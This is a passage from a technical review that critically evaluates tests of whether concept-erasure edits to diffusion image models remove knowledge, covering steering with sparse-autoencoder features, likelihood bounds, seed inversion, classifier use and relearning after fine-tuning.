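Shi and colleagues' method, SAE-Audit, compares the activations of the original and edited models. Activations are the numbers that the U-Net's layers pass to one another. The method uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Shi and colleagues trained the autoencoders on the original model only, so they could describe both models with the same dictionary.

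Shi and colleagues ran pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "cat" and "dog" in the same scene, and kept the cases in which the original model drew the cat and the edited model didn't. A feature's response to the concept is the difference between its values for the two prompts. For example, a feature whose average response to "cat" falls from 2.0 in the original model to 0.2 in the edited one has lost 90% of its response. The researchers chose 30 features that had responded strongly and reliably in the original model and had lost most of that response. They combined the original model's values for these features into one fixed signal and added it to the edited model's activations as it drew new scenes.

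The study covers six erasure methods and thirteen concepts. For comparison, it also added a signal of the same kind built from randomly chosen features. A concept counted as recovered if its detection rate was at least 20 percentage points higher than with the random signal and the result passed a statistical test. The table gives detection rates, in percent, for the three methods this report has described in most detail. In these cases, the detection rate with the random signal never exceeded 8%.

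| Concept | Original model | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100 | 74 | 10 | 76 |
| Bicycle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Truck | 100 | 96 | 79 | 62 |
| Fire hydrant | 100 | 69 | 18 | 92 |
| Van Gogh | 68 | 12 | 0 | 15 |
| Monet | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seurat | 84 | 94 | 55 | 78 |
| Kirchner | 89 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Pikachu | 100 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Spider-Man | 100 | 24 | 4 | 55 |

Across all six methods, objects came back in 21 of the 23 combinations of concept and method that Shi and colleagues could test. Styles came back in 5 of 19 combinations, and all 5 involved Seurat's style. Copyrighted characters and logos came back in 9 of 20.

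### How far to trust the audit's numbers

The numbers in the table are probably too high. Shi and colleagues built the signal twice for each combination, using two rules for choosing the layers, and report the better result. Of the 67 combinations, 22 met the criterion for recovery under one rule, 37 under the other, and 40 under at least one. They also made some design choices after seeing results on the test scenes, and they call all their results exploratory. When they fixed the method in advance and generated new pictures of cats with a UCE model, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48, against 0 of 48 for the random signal. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, but 15% is far below 76%, and the gap is smaller than their own 20-point margin. In a trial on FLUX.1-schnell, a newer model, English springer spaniels appeared in 11 of 48 pictures, against 8 of 48 for the random signal, a difference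 that chance could easily produce.

Some detections weren't useful recoveries. The signal sometimes produced cat fur without a cat. With bicycles, it filled pictures with repeated frames that crowded out the person the prompt had asked for. But in one sample from the UCE model, human raters found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 pictures with the signal and 1 of 20 with the random signal.

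The low figures for styles don't show that erasure destroyed the styles. Shi and colleagues also tried a simpler signal, the average difference between the original model's activations for the two prompts, without picking out features. It recovered styles in 37% of cases, compared with 24% for their own method, and brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner. A style may depend on small changes in many features, in which case thirty would miss most of it. The detector for styles is also weaker, since it recognised Monet in only 47% of the original model's pictures.

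For Seurat, by contrast, ESD-x models that received the signal passed the detector's test more often than the original model did, 94% against 84%. A check on two of the Seurat results found that the detector's classification was sensitive to "pointillism" as a competing label, so the signal may simply have covered the pictures in dots.

### What the random signal rules out

The random signal is a good control for the possibility that any disturbance of the right size might make an edited model draw cats again. Shi and colleagues also tried adding the signal for a different concept, which recovered the target in only 4% of cases. Recovering cats therefore depends on a signal specific to cats.

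Such a signal could still supply the cat. Shi and colleagues warn that both the dictionary and the signal's values carry information about the concept from the original model. They list "the synthesis of target content from supplied information" among the possible explanations, and say that how much the edited model retains is unresolved. One of their checks supports the warning, because the signal could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it.

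However, the signal is the same at every position in the picture and for every prompt, which limits what it can supply. Like a text embedding, it contains no outline of a cat, so the placement of the ears has to come from the edited model. The failures fit this account, since we'd expect fur without a cat and endlessly repeated bicycle frames if every part of a picture were pushed equally towards one concept.

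For five of the six methods, the answer is partly known in advance. ESD-x, UCE, SPEED, MACE and SDErasure changed only cross-attention weights in these models, so all the other layers are identical to the original's. If those layers receive something close to the signal that "cat" used to produce, they will behave roughly as before. Recovering a cat confirms that these unedited layers can still draw one.

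ESD-u is the informative case because it changes only the layers outside cross-attention. Averaged over the four objects in the table, recovery was about 52% for ESD-u, against 85% for ESD-x and 83% for UCE. With ESD-u, cats and fire hydrants mostly failed to return, while bicycles and trucks mostly did. Lu and colleagues also found a lower recovery rate with learned embeddings for ESD-u (31.8%) than for ESD-x (65.9%). Both results suggest that ESD-u damages something that cross-attention edits leave intact, but neither test can establish whether this is knowledge of the concept.

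Another problem is that Shi and colleagues chose the features by comparing the two models while they were drawing different pictures. If the original model is halfway through a cat and the edited one is halfway through something else, cat features will be weaker in the edited model even if it can still respond normally to a cat. Shi and colleagues checked this for cats and UCE by giving both models the same noisy latent. The edited model's response was still weaker, so the edit does reduce it. But this test produced a mostly different list of weakened features, with an overlap equivalent to about 8 shared features out of 30. They haven't yet tested whether a signal built from the second list would bring the cat back.

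### The missing control

The most important comparison is the same test on a model that never had the concept, such as one trained on data filtered to exclude it. Testing with a random signal or a signal for another concept does not provide this comparison. Lu and colleagues compare edited models only with the original and with one another. Shi and colleagues make the same comparisons and also test alternative signals.

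Learned embeddings achieved 71.2% recovery with UCE. If the same procedure produced recognisable churches 5% of the time in a model trained without churches, nearly all of that recovery would come from what UCE left in the weights. If it produced them 65% of the time, the test would mostly measure how easily a capable model can build a church from castles and clock towers, and the high figure for UCE would show little more than that UCE does no general damage.

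Gradient ascent can't stand in for a model that has never seen a church. Such a model has no particular tendency to avoid churches, and its knowledge of castles is intact. Gradient ascent trains a model to fail on churches, which may make it resist recovery more than a model that never had the concept. Its 0.6% rate could therefore be well below the rate for a model that has never seen a church. In that case, the edit would have left information about churches in the weights as a learned resistance to drawing them.

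For SAE-Audit, the control needs an extra step. A signal taken from one model doesn't work in another that was trained separately, because the two arrange their activations differently. An edited model can use the original's signal only because its weights started as the original's. Researchers could get around this by training a model on images without cats, teaching a copy of it to draw cats, and adding the copy's signal to the model that had never seen one. If cats appeared, that would show the signal can produce them by itself, so a cat from an edited model would no longer be good evidence that the edit had left the model's knowledge of cats in place.

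## Denoising loss and likelihood on images of the concept

The recovery tests all judge a model by an image it generates, and the test's input may have supplied part of that image. We can measure the denoising loss without generating an image, by adding noise to a photograph of a church and checking how well the edited model estimates that noise. Every model gets the same photograph, so a difference between the edited model and the original must come from the weights. The loss is also relevant to Lu and colleagues' definition of destruction, a fall in the unconditional likelihood, because a model's loss on an image gives a lower bound on the image's likelihood under that model.

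### How the loss bounds the likelihood

The probability of a picture is the total probability of all the denoising paths that end in it. Nobody can add up every path, but adding noise to the picture gives plausible ones. Let $q$ be the distribution of paths that we get this way. Then, for a prompt $y$,

$$\log p_\theta(z_0\mid y)=\log\mathbb E_q\left[\frac{p_\theta(z_{0\ldots T}\mid y)}{q(z_{1\ldots T}\mid z_0)}\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb E_q\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(z_{0\ldots T}\mid y)}{q(z_{1\ldots T}\mid z_0)}\right]$$

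The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side splits into one term per step. As in the derivation of concept ablation, each term compares two Gaussians of equal variance, so it reduces to a squared difference between noises:

$$\log p_\theta(z_0\mid y)\ \ge\ K-\sum_t w_t\,\mathbb E\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,y,t)\|^2,\qquad w_t=\tfrac12\left(\frac{r_{t-1}}{r_t}-1\right)$$

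Here $r_t=\alpha_t/(1-\alpha_t)$ is the signal-to-noise ratio at step $t$, and the formula for $w_t$ applies from the second step on. The constant $K$ doesn't depend on the weights or the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two models on the same image.

A tiny change in the denoising loss can correspond to a huge change in likelihood. If an edit raises the loss by 0.001 per number in the latent at every noise level, on a scale where a network that always predicts zero noise scores about 1, then with 16,384 numbers in the latent and Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule, the bound on log-likelihood falls by about 100 nats. This lowers the bound on the likelihood itself by a factor of more than $10^{40}$.

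On the same schedule, the likelihood bound weights step 2 about 150 times as heavily as step 500, whereas the ordinary training loss weights them equally. The likelihood therefore depends mostly on fine texture, and an edit could disrupt denoising at the noise levels where a shape becomes recognizable as a church without changing the total much. Plotting the loss against the noise level would be more informative.

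Second, the inequality guarantees that a picture with a low loss still has a high probability, but it doesn't guarantee that a picture with a high loss has a low probability. The test can therefore give firmer evidence that a model has kept a concept than that it has lost one.

### The exact likelihood

An idealized deterministic sampler, one that takes infinitely many tiny steps, gives an equation instead of a bound. It moves each latent along a differential equation $dz/dt=f_\theta(z,t,y)$, called the probability flow, so that every picture has exactly one starting noise, or seed. The log density of the picture is then

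$$\log p_\theta(z_0\mid y)=\log\mathcal N(z_T;0,I)+\int_0^T\nabla\!\cdot f_\theta(z_t,t,y)\,dt$$

The first term measures how likely the seed is. The second, the volume term, measures how much the sampler squeezes or spreads out the space around the seed as it turns the seed into a picture. If a small region of seeds spreads over a large region of pictures, each picture gets a smaller share of the probability, and the term is negative.

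The volume term takes more work to compute, because it depends on how each coordinate of the prediction changes with the latent. We can estimate it with random probes without computing all 16,384 derivatives. For Stable Diffusion, both formulas give the density of the compressed latent, so they don't account for the decoder, which the erasure methods don't change.

### The prompt that accompanies the picture

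The prompt used to measure the loss on a church photograph determines which account the measurement can test. In the single coordinate from the ESD example, the original model predicts 0.5 for "church" and 0.2 without a prompt. Suppose that its prediction for "church" is right, so that the noise in this coordinate averages 0.5 on partly noised church pictures. The avoidable part of the loss is the squared distance between a model's prediction and 0.5. Suppose also that a neutral prompt such as "a photo" gives the same prediction as an empty one.

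| Prompt | Original model | ESD, $\eta=1$ | Redirected to the empty prompt | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "church" | 0 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| "a photo" | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| empty | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

The last column lowers both predictions by 0.3, which leaves guidance intact. The third and fourth columns are both forms of avoidance.

In the first row, every edit raises the loss, and destruction gives the same figure as redirection. A researcher who measured the loss only with the caption "church" might therefore conclude that the model had forgotten churches. The second and third rows distinguish the accounts, because avoidance predicts no change there and destruction predicts a rise.

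The neutral prompt is useful because some methods specifically protect the empty prompt. Hong and colleagues and CoreUnlearn both penalize changes in the model's prediction for the empty prompt, so the loss could stay flat for that prompt while rising for "a photo". A neutral prompt should not hint at the concept, since "a photo of a steeple" would partly test the edit's effect on related words.

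Repeating the measurements on images of other concepts would show whether the damage is specific to the erased one. If the loss rises as much on golf balls as on churches, the edit has made the whole network worse. Both models should get the same noise samples, or the difference between random draws could easily exceed the effect of the edit.

Even a clear rise in denoising loss on church images alone would be stronger evidence that the model assigns them lower probability than that it has lost knowledge of churches. A network could keep everything it needs to draw a church and still suppress every church that begins to appear, as described in the section on definitions.

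### Inverting pictures of an erased concept

Rusanovsky and colleagues measured the likelihood of an image's seed rather than of the image itself. They applied the inversion test from the section on definitions to nine erasure methods and six concepts: churches, garbage trucks, parachutes, tench, Van Gogh's style and explicit images. They did not test every method on every concept.

The ratio divides the distance between the concept's seeds and random noise by the same distance for captioned photographs from the COCO dataset. A high ratio means pictures of the concept are harder to reach.

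The table gives their results for the objects and the style. PSNR measures, in decibels, how closely the reconstruction matches the original picture pixel by pixel.

| Concept | PSNR, unedited model | PSNR, edited models | Ratio, unedited model | Ratio, edited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 28.7 | 28.7–28.8 | 2.06 | 1.78–2.17 |
| Garbage truck | 29.0 | 28.9–29.0 | 1.98 | 1.05–1.98 |
| Parachute | 32.5 | 32.3–32.5 | 2.17 | 1.77–2.43 |
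| Tench | 31.4 | 31.4 | 0.52 | 0.42–1.03 |
| Van Gogh | 27.6 | 27.3–27.6 | 1.76 | 1.18–1.77 |

Every edited model reconstructed images of the concept above the 25-decibel threshold. The highest ratio was for parachutes after ESD (2.49 in the main text, 2.43 in the appendix). Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the methods make a concept harder to reach through text but leave images of it plausible under the model.

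The unedited model is the most important comparison in their results, because nothing has been erased from it, yet it scores nearly the same as the edited models. The edits therefore barely changed what the test measures. This could be because the edits left the models' knowledge intact or because the test has little to do with knowledge.

Some details favour the second reading. Rusanovsky and colleagues point out that reconstruction quality varied with the texture of the pictures, and was lower for Van Gogh's brushstrokes and church bricks than for a parachute against an empty sky. They also take a ratio below 1 as a sign that a model erased only the words. But the unedited model has a ratio of 0.52 on tench, so a low ratio may only reflect how pictures of tench differ from COCO photographs.

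The highest ratio isn't a reliable sign of good erasure either. ESD reduced the distance between pictures of parachutes and random noise from 453,100 in the unedited model to 386,000, so by this measure it made parachutes slightly easier to reach. The ratio rose only because the distance for the reference photographs fell by a larger proportion, from 209,100 to 159,100.

The concept's seeds probably look likely only because the seeds of ordinary photographs are unlikely too. The distances are probably squared, as the paper's illustration suggested. If so, a parachute's seed typically scores about 620 away from the average for random noise. The standard deviation for random noise is only 91, so a random draw would essentially never land that far out. The seeds of the reference photographs, at about 400, are not much better.

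### Many seeds for one picture

Rusanovsky and colleagues then asked whether one picture could have several distant seeds. They started from random COCO photographs and adjusted each one's latent until the decoder turned it into the target picture. Inverting these latents gave a different seed for each starting photograph. They did this for five target pictures per concept, with ten seeds per picture.

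The seeds were far apart and reproduced the pictures less faithfully. For churches, the reconstructions averaged about 23 decibels, below the first experiment's threshold. The ratio for Van Gogh reached 6.57 after ESD, but it was already 4.89 in the unedited model. Rusanovsky and colleagues think that fully erasing a concept may be intractable because there are so many seeds.

This experiment tests the decoder more than the U-Net, because the search for distinct starting points uses only the decoder. The decoder maps many slightly different latents to almost the same picture, and an edit to the U-Net can't remove that redundancy. In the experiment, the seeds for one picture also all lay at nearly the same distance from the picture's original seed, as if on a sphere, but almost any scatter of points in a space of 16,384 dimensions would look like that.

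### A likely seed and an unlikely picture

Seed likelihood omits the volume term, and this can reverse the answer. Suppose two models each produce a single number. The first draws it from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the second from one with standard deviation 100, so their samplers multiply the seed by 1 and by 100. Suppose we then invert the "picture" $x=1$ with each model.

| Spread | Seed | Density of the seed | Density of the picture |
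|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.399 | 0.004 |

The second model's seed is more likely, but the model is about 60 times less likely to produce the picture. It spreads its probability over a much wider range of numbers, so little of it falls near 1.

In a latent space the effect can be far larger, because the stretching factors multiply across dimensions. If an edit made the sampler stretch each of the 16,384 coordinates by 1% more, the volume term would lower the picture's log density by about 163 nats. That drop is nearly twice the standard deviation of the seed score for random noise, but it wouldn't appear in the seed score.

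The extreme case is a network that has learned nothing and predicts zero noise for every input. Inversion then only shrinks the latent's values, to about 0.07 times the originals, so the seed is a faint copy of the picture. Sampling multiplies the seed by about 14.6 and returns the picture exactly, except for the decoder's error.

This empty network would do very well on the test for remembered concepts. Its reconstructions would exceed 25 decibels for nearly any picture that the decoder can reproduce. All its seeds would be close to zero, so the concept's seeds and the reference seeds would be almost equally far from random noise, and the ratio would be about 1. The seeds' absolute density would also be nearly the highest possible. But the picture would be much less probable than under a model that produced plain Gaussian static, because the volume term for stretching 16,384 coordinates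 by a factor of 14.6 lowers the log-likelihood by about 43,900 nats.

Including the volume term in the measurement, or measuring the denoising loss itself, would avoid this mistake. The empty network's loss is about 1 on every image, which is the loss of a network that always predicts zero.

### Inversion on an untrained network

An experiment supports the worry about inversion. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran inversion on an untrained U-Net with random weights and still reconstructed recognisable photographs of a well-known singer, including the scene.

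*TINA* (2026) introduced a more accurate form of inversion that uses an empty prompt, and called a successful reconstruction "definitive proof that the visual knowledge persists". But the random network also reconstructed its targets by that method. *TINA+*, a later paper by the same researchers, accepts that resemblance alone doesn't show that a model has kept a concept.

Xiang and colleagues diagnosed the false results by the length of the latent. Adding noise to a latent $z_0$ should give it an average squared length of

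$$m_t=\alpha_t\|z_0\|^2+(1-\alpha_t)D,\qquad D=16{,}384$$

They subtract $m_t$ from the actual squared length and divide by the standard deviation that random noise would produce. In Stable Diffusion, the inverted latents roughly followed the expected path. In the random network, they shrank when they should have grown, as they do in the network that always predicts zero. The final seed from the zero-predicting network would have a squared length about 90 standard deviations below the expected value.

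Their remedy keeps the inversion away from latents whose squared length is more than 10 standard deviations below the expected value. With this constraint, the random network's reconstructions became much worse, and the detector did not identify the singer in any of the three published examples.

At the last step, the check uses the same information as the seed likelihood of Rusanovsky and colleagues, because the density of a Gaussian seed depends only on its length. But the check compares the seed's length directly with that of random noise, without dividing by the figure for other pictures. It also examines the latents at earlier steps.

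The constraint removes the crudest false results, but subtler ones remain because a seed of ordinary length can still contain the outline of a church. Xiang and colleagues describe their check as weak, meant to rule out gross failures. A random network lacks all visual knowledge, while the model we care about would lack only knowledge of churches. A model trained on everything except churches would presumably produce latents of normal length, and could pass the check while rebuilding a church from its general ability to draw stone, sky and straight lines.

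### Recovery rates that hardly depend on the method

Xiang and colleagues applied the constrained inversion to twelve erasure methods in all, eight on the objects and eight on Van Gogh's style. They fed the resulting seeds back into the edited models with an empty prompt and counted how often a classifier recognised the concept. The last column shows the strongest of the text-based searches they ran for comparison.

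| Concept | Inversion, average (%) | Inversion, lowest to highest method (%) | Text search, lowest to highest method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 89.5 | 78–94 | 4–98 |
| Garbage truck | 79.3 | 66–90 | 6–100 |
| Parachute | 88.5 | 80–94 | 6–100 |
| Tench | 75.0 | 64–82 | 2–100 |
| Van Gogh | 66.8 | 46–74 | 0–88 |

They read the high rates as evidence that current methods cut the connection between text and image without removing the visual knowledge. Their best example is AdvUnlearn, where text searches brought churches back in at most 8% of attempts but inversion did so in 92%. AdvUnlearn works best as an edit to the text encoder, which would leave the U-Net unchanged. If they tested that version, the avoidance account predicts a high rate with an empty prompt.

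But inversion gives most of the methods suspiciously similar recovery rates, whereas the text searches recover almost nothing from some methods and almost everything from others. The inversion rates depend more on the concept than on the method. In the experiments by Rusanovsky and colleagues, classifiers recognised 96% of the unedited model's reconstructions of churches and parachutes, 82% for garbage trucks and 78% for tench. The averages in the table are a few points lower, in nearly the same order. Much of the variation therefore seems to reflect how well classifiers recognise reconstructions of each concept.

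STEREO is the exception, with the lowest or nearly the lowest rate for every concept in the table, including 46% for Van Gogh against 60% to 74% for the other methods. The difference is too consistent to be chance, so its weights do affect the result. But STEREO also does a lot of damage to unrelated concepts, and a worse network may be harder to invert accurately. Inverting pictures of golf balls through a model with churches erased would help to show whether the low rates come from this general damage or from erasing the concept itself.

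Xiang and colleagues also compared seeds with learned embeddings. For Van Gogh after ESD, embeddings recovered the style in 8% of cases and seeds in 60%. For tench after STEREO, the figures were 2% and 66%. They attribute the gap to knowledge that text can't reach, but part of it must come from how much information each input can hold. An embedding has 768 numbers, while a seed has 16,384, as many as the compressed picture itself. A seed can therefore encode the whole picture, as it does with the network that always predicts zero.

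All of these studies also seem to have used pictures generated by the unedited Stable Diffusion. Xiang and colleagues describe the protocol that way, and Rusanovsky and colleagues cite the same one. The original model gives such pictures high probability, so they should be easier than real photographs for a lightly edited copy to denoise. The ratio also compares generated pictures of the concept with real photographs from COCO, so the two sets differ in more than the concept.

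### Seeds from the original model

Weng and colleagues ran a variant that comes closer to testing the weights. Besides using the edited model for both inversion and generation, they gave it seeds from the original model. The table shows how often the erased category reappeared under four prompts, averaged over ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks.

| Seed from | Prompt | ESD (%) | UCE (%) | Receler (%) |
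|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited model | empty | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Edited model | "image" | 70.7 | 74.7 | 77.3 |
| Edited model | "object" | 55.7 | 47.9 | 56.9 |
| Edited model | category name | 57.5 | 91.2 | 59.7 |
| Original model | empty | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Original model | "image" | 40.7 | 58.9 | 44.8 |
| Original model | "object" | 53.1 | 36.9 | 54.4 |
| Original model | category name | 39.5 | 34.7 | 28.0 |

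The first row has the highest figures but is the least informative. When the same network turns an image into noise and then regenerates it, the image will be recovered if both steps are accurate, whatever the network has learned. Receler, whose adversarial training protects it well against prompts, reaches 94.4%, in line with the others.

The lower figures for "image" and "object" probably come from guidance. Weng and colleagues generated at a guidance scale of 7.5, which exaggerates the effect of any non-empty prompt, so the sampler no longer retraces the inversion path. Guidance has no effect when the prompt is empty. The drop from 93% with an empty prompt to 56% with "object" may therefore have nothing to do with erasure.

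When the seed comes from the original model, the round trip is no longer guaranteed, because the edited network has to follow the original model's path. With an empty prompt, it will do so if its unconditional prediction is still the same. UCE returned the category in 95.2% of pictures, which is good evidence that it left the unconditional prediction nearly unchanged, as we'd expect from an edit to the keys and values of a few names.

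For UCE with the category name as the prompt, seeds from the UCE model itself brought the category back in 91.2% of pictures, almost as often as with an empty prompt. Seeds from the original model brought it back in 34.7%. Both results make sense if the name now acts much like an empty prompt in the edited model but still meant "ship" in the original model that produced the seeds.

ESD's average rate, by contrast, fell to 57.3% with the original model's seeds and an empty prompt, so the edit had changed the unconditional prediction, even though its loss has no term for that prediction. Rates ranged from 30% for trucks and 34% for deer to 81% for frogs and automobiles. This is the kind of evidence the destruction account needs, but it comes from a method that Lu and colleagues classify as avoidance.

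I wouldn't put much weight on this result yet. Weng and colleagues tested only the erased categories, so we don't know how often a model with cats erased would fail the same test on pictures of dogs. If it fails as often on dogs, the edit has shifted the unconditional prediction in general. They also repeated the test with seeds from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is closely related to the version they had edited, and ESD's rate rose to 89.9%. If the edit had made cats improbable under an empty prompt, seeds from a slightly different network should not have recovered them so easily.

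Weng and colleagues suggest that the foreign seeds fall outside the region where the edit learned to suppress the concept. If so, the edit works only within a limited region, which seems more like avoidance than destruction. UCE's rate fell instead, from 95.2% to 78.1%. Since UCE hardly changes the unconditional prediction, 78.1% may be roughly what the unedited model would score with the same foreign seeds. ESD would then have scored higher than the unedited model, which neither account predicts.

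### The edited model as a classifier

The loss can also show whether a model still connects a picture with a word, without generating anything. Li et al. introduced the method in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023). It computes the loss on one picture with several captions in turn, and the caption with the lowest loss is the model's answer. Let $L(z_0,c)$ be the weighted loss from the bound. If we treat the bound as if it were the likelihood and all captions as equally common, Bayes' rule gives

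$$p_\theta(c\mid z_0)\approx\frac{e^{-L(z_0,c)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{-L(z_0,c')}}$$

The same noise samples should go with every caption, because the captions change the loss much less than the noise does.

Contrary to what one might guess, in the two pure cases the edited model that fails to recognise churches has only been steered away from them, and the one that succeeds has forgotten them. The small model with three kinds of picture shows why. In the original version, a picture of a church has a probability of 90% with the caption "church", 60% with "steeple" and 10% with an empty caption. Dividing each figure by their total gives the classifier's answer, and the same calculation applies to the other two models.

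| Caption | Original model | Relabelled model | Lowered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "church" | 56% | 1% | 83% |
| "steeple" | 38% | 85% | 17% |
| empty | 6% | 14% | 1% |

The relabelled model still generates churches as often as before without a prompt, but it now classifies a picture of a church as a steeple. The lowered model almost never generates a church, yet it identifies a picture of one with more confidence than the original model did. The classifier compares captions for a single picture, so a drop in that picture's probability under every caption mostly cancels out.

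The classifier thus measures the guidance term, $\log p(c\mid z_t)$, and the loss with an empty prompt measures the other term, $\log p(z_t)$. Using both would show how an edit changes each term, which a recovery rate can't do. A model edited with UCE should keep its loss on church photographs but fail to classify them. An edit that destroyed the concept and left guidance intact should raise the loss but leave classification working. Gradient ascent on captioned pictures, which probably disturbs both terms, should raise the loss and make classification fail, and the loss on golf balls would show how much of that failure is general damage.

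## Whether fast relearning shows that knowledge remains

Most of the tests so far leave the edited weights unchanged, but in relearning tests, researchers train the edited model a little more and see whether it can generate churches again. The reasoning is the same as for human memory. Someone who took French at school relearns it faster than a beginner learns it, which suggests that they retained some of it.

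Fast relearning is hard to interpret without knowing which pictures the extra training used. A model retrained on pictures of churches may be learning again what a church looks like. But if it can generate churches again after training only on pictures of trout and roses, it almost certainly kept some knowledge of churches, because those pictures couldn't have taught it what one looks like.

### Training on pictures of the concept

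In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang used ESD and UCE to erase ten kinds of object and five painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the edited models in two ways. The first was 500 steps of DreamBooth, which trains on a few pictures of the concept paired with a rare word. It is a technique for teaching a model something new, such as what your own dog looks like. The second was about 200 steps of reverse guidance, which they call ESD-Attack. It runs ESD's objective with the sign flipped, which pushes the prediction for "church" towards churches.

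The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the object and, for styles, the CLIP similarity between the picture and a description of the style.

| Edit and concepts | Unedited model | After erasure | After reverse guidance | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, objects | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE, objects | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |
| ESD, styles | 0.219 | 0.093 | 0.217 | 0.666 |
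| UCE, styles | 0.211 | 0.100 | 0.259 | 0.459 |

(The first two UCE style figures are averages of the five published scores, which don't match the averages printed below them.)

Liu and Zhang infer that ESD and UCE suppress a concept without removing it, leaving the ability to draw it dormant. That may well be true, but DreamBooth is poor evidence for it, because people use DreamBooth to add things that a model never knew. Liu and Zhang come close to this objection when they describe a "paradox" in which personalization techniques can restore any concept that erasure takes out. If so, those techniques would also teach churches to a model that had never seen one, so their success doesn't show what the erased model kept.

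Some of the DreamBooth results look like new learning. After UCE, training on chain saws raised recognition to 98.5%, compared with 77.3% for the unedited model. After ESD, the CLIP score for Caravaggio rose to 0.971, compared with 0.226 before any edit, and a model can't recover more of Caravaggio than it had. (A CLIP score that high is also suspicious.) Training on golf balls had the opposite effect, as the UCE model still drew them in 68.5% of pictures after the edit but in only 15.0% after DreamBooth.

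Reverse guidance seems like better evidence, since it needs no photographs. Its training target is the prediction for a related prompt, such as "a photo of a building", plus a multiple of the concept direction. The concept direction is the difference that the word "church" makes to the prediction, and the target depends on which model supplies it. In the single-coordinate ESD example, the original model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 for "church", and the ESD model predicts $-0.1$ for "church". Suppose "building" gives 0.4 and the multiple is 1.

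- If the original model supplies the direction, the target is $0.4+(0.5-0.2)=0.7$, and at a guidance scale of 7.5 the sampler uses $0.2+7.5\times(0.7-0.2)=3.95$, strongly towards churches.
- If a frozen copy of the ESD model supplies it, the target is $0.4+(-0.1-0.2)=0.1$, and the sampler uses $-0.55$, still away from churches.

Liu and Zhang say at one point that the method uses signals inside the erased model, but their formula doesn't make clear whether the direction came from the frozen ESD model or the original. A return to 76.7%, slightly above the unedited model, would be surprising if the frozen ESD model had supplied the direction. If the original did, the training copied the concept from a model that still had it.

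They also timed the process for cassette players, and either kind of training took less than seven minutes. But the unedited model draws a recognisable cassette player only 6.75% of the time, so there was hardly anything to restore. The time also seems to reflect a number of steps fixed in advance, so it doesn't show when the concept came back.

Their formal argument has a similar gap. In it, a concept counts as not removed if a small change to the weights and the prompt gives pictures of it a probability above zero. Any model with a standard sampler meets that condition, as explained in the section on definitions.

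### Training on pictures of other things

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased automobiles, ships and birds together from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then trained the edited models for 1,000 steps on a few dozen pictures of other things, such as trout, bees, roses and oak trees. They call the return of an erased concept after such training "concept resurgence" and present it as a risk for anyone who fine-tunes a published model for an innocent purpose.

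George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, chose the training pictures more carefully. They had a language model list ten concepts progressively less related to the target. For golf balls, the list runs from golf clubs and golf tees through tennis balls and frisbees to yoga mats and piano keyboards. They generated 50 pictures of each concept with Stable Diffusion 3, a different model from the one they had edited, and used a classifier to remove any picture that contained a golf ball. Then they trained the edited model on the ten concepts one after another.

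The table shows how often the erased concept appeared, in percent, before and after the unrelated training. *The Illusion of Unlearning* used ESD-u. The unedited model scored 98% on both golf balls and Van Gogh.

| Method | Automobiles, ships and birds | Golf balls | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 19 → 99 | 0 → 54 | 8 → 44 |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 100 | not tested | 13 → 60 |
| SalUn | 83 → 91 | 0 → 46 | 15 → 70 |
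| MACE | 5 → 3 | 0 → 15 | not tested |
| UCE | 2 → 3 | 1 → 11 | 31 → 53 |
| Receler | not tested | 0 → 4 | 0 → 13 |
| Concept ablation | not tested | 63 → 96 | 96 → 94 |

A few of these rows can't show a concept returning because the erasure had barely worked. SalUn, which retrains only the weights that matter most for the target, had hardly erased the three objects, and concept ablation had left Van Gogh almost untouched. But the models erased with ESD and EraseDiff drew automobiles, ships and birds almost every time after training on forty-odd pictures of fish, insects and plants. Those pictures don't show what an automobile looks like, so the shapes must have come from the weights.

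Language models behave similarly. Doshi and Stickland (2024) found in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore what two unlearning methods had suppressed.

"Unrelated" may be too strong a word, partly because neighbouring concepts can teach the model something about the target. Van Gogh's style came back after training on Impressionism, Neo-Impressionism and Expressionism, among other styles, and a model might combine those into something that passes for Van Gogh. The golf-ball list has the same problem, since it includes close concepts such as golf tees. It would help to know whether golf balls came back before or after the model had seen golf tees, but the supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning* describes the training order once as increasing similarity to the target and once as increasing distance from it.

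The other possible explanation is that the model can already draw something similar to the erased concept. Suriyakumar and colleagues erased automobiles but not trucks. The text encoder places the two words near each other, so a model never trained on automobiles might draw something truck-like for the word "automobile", and CLIP might classify it as one. As with the recovery tests, the missing control is a model never trained on automobiles that is given the same trout-and-roses training.

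### Why a concept can stay away even though the model kept it

UCE did well in the test on unrelated pictures, but that may not mean it removes more than ESD does. Learned embeddings easily brought erased objects back from UCE models, which suggests that the concepts were still there.

An invented model with three weights shows how a model can keep a concept even if unrelated training doesn't bring it back. The weight $s$ helps to draw everything, $v$ holds the details of churches, and $n$ connects the word "church" to those details. All three are 1 in the original model, and the prompt "church" works only if all three are close to 1. Training on trout pulls $s$ back to 1, because drawing trout also uses it, but doesn't change $v$ or $n$.

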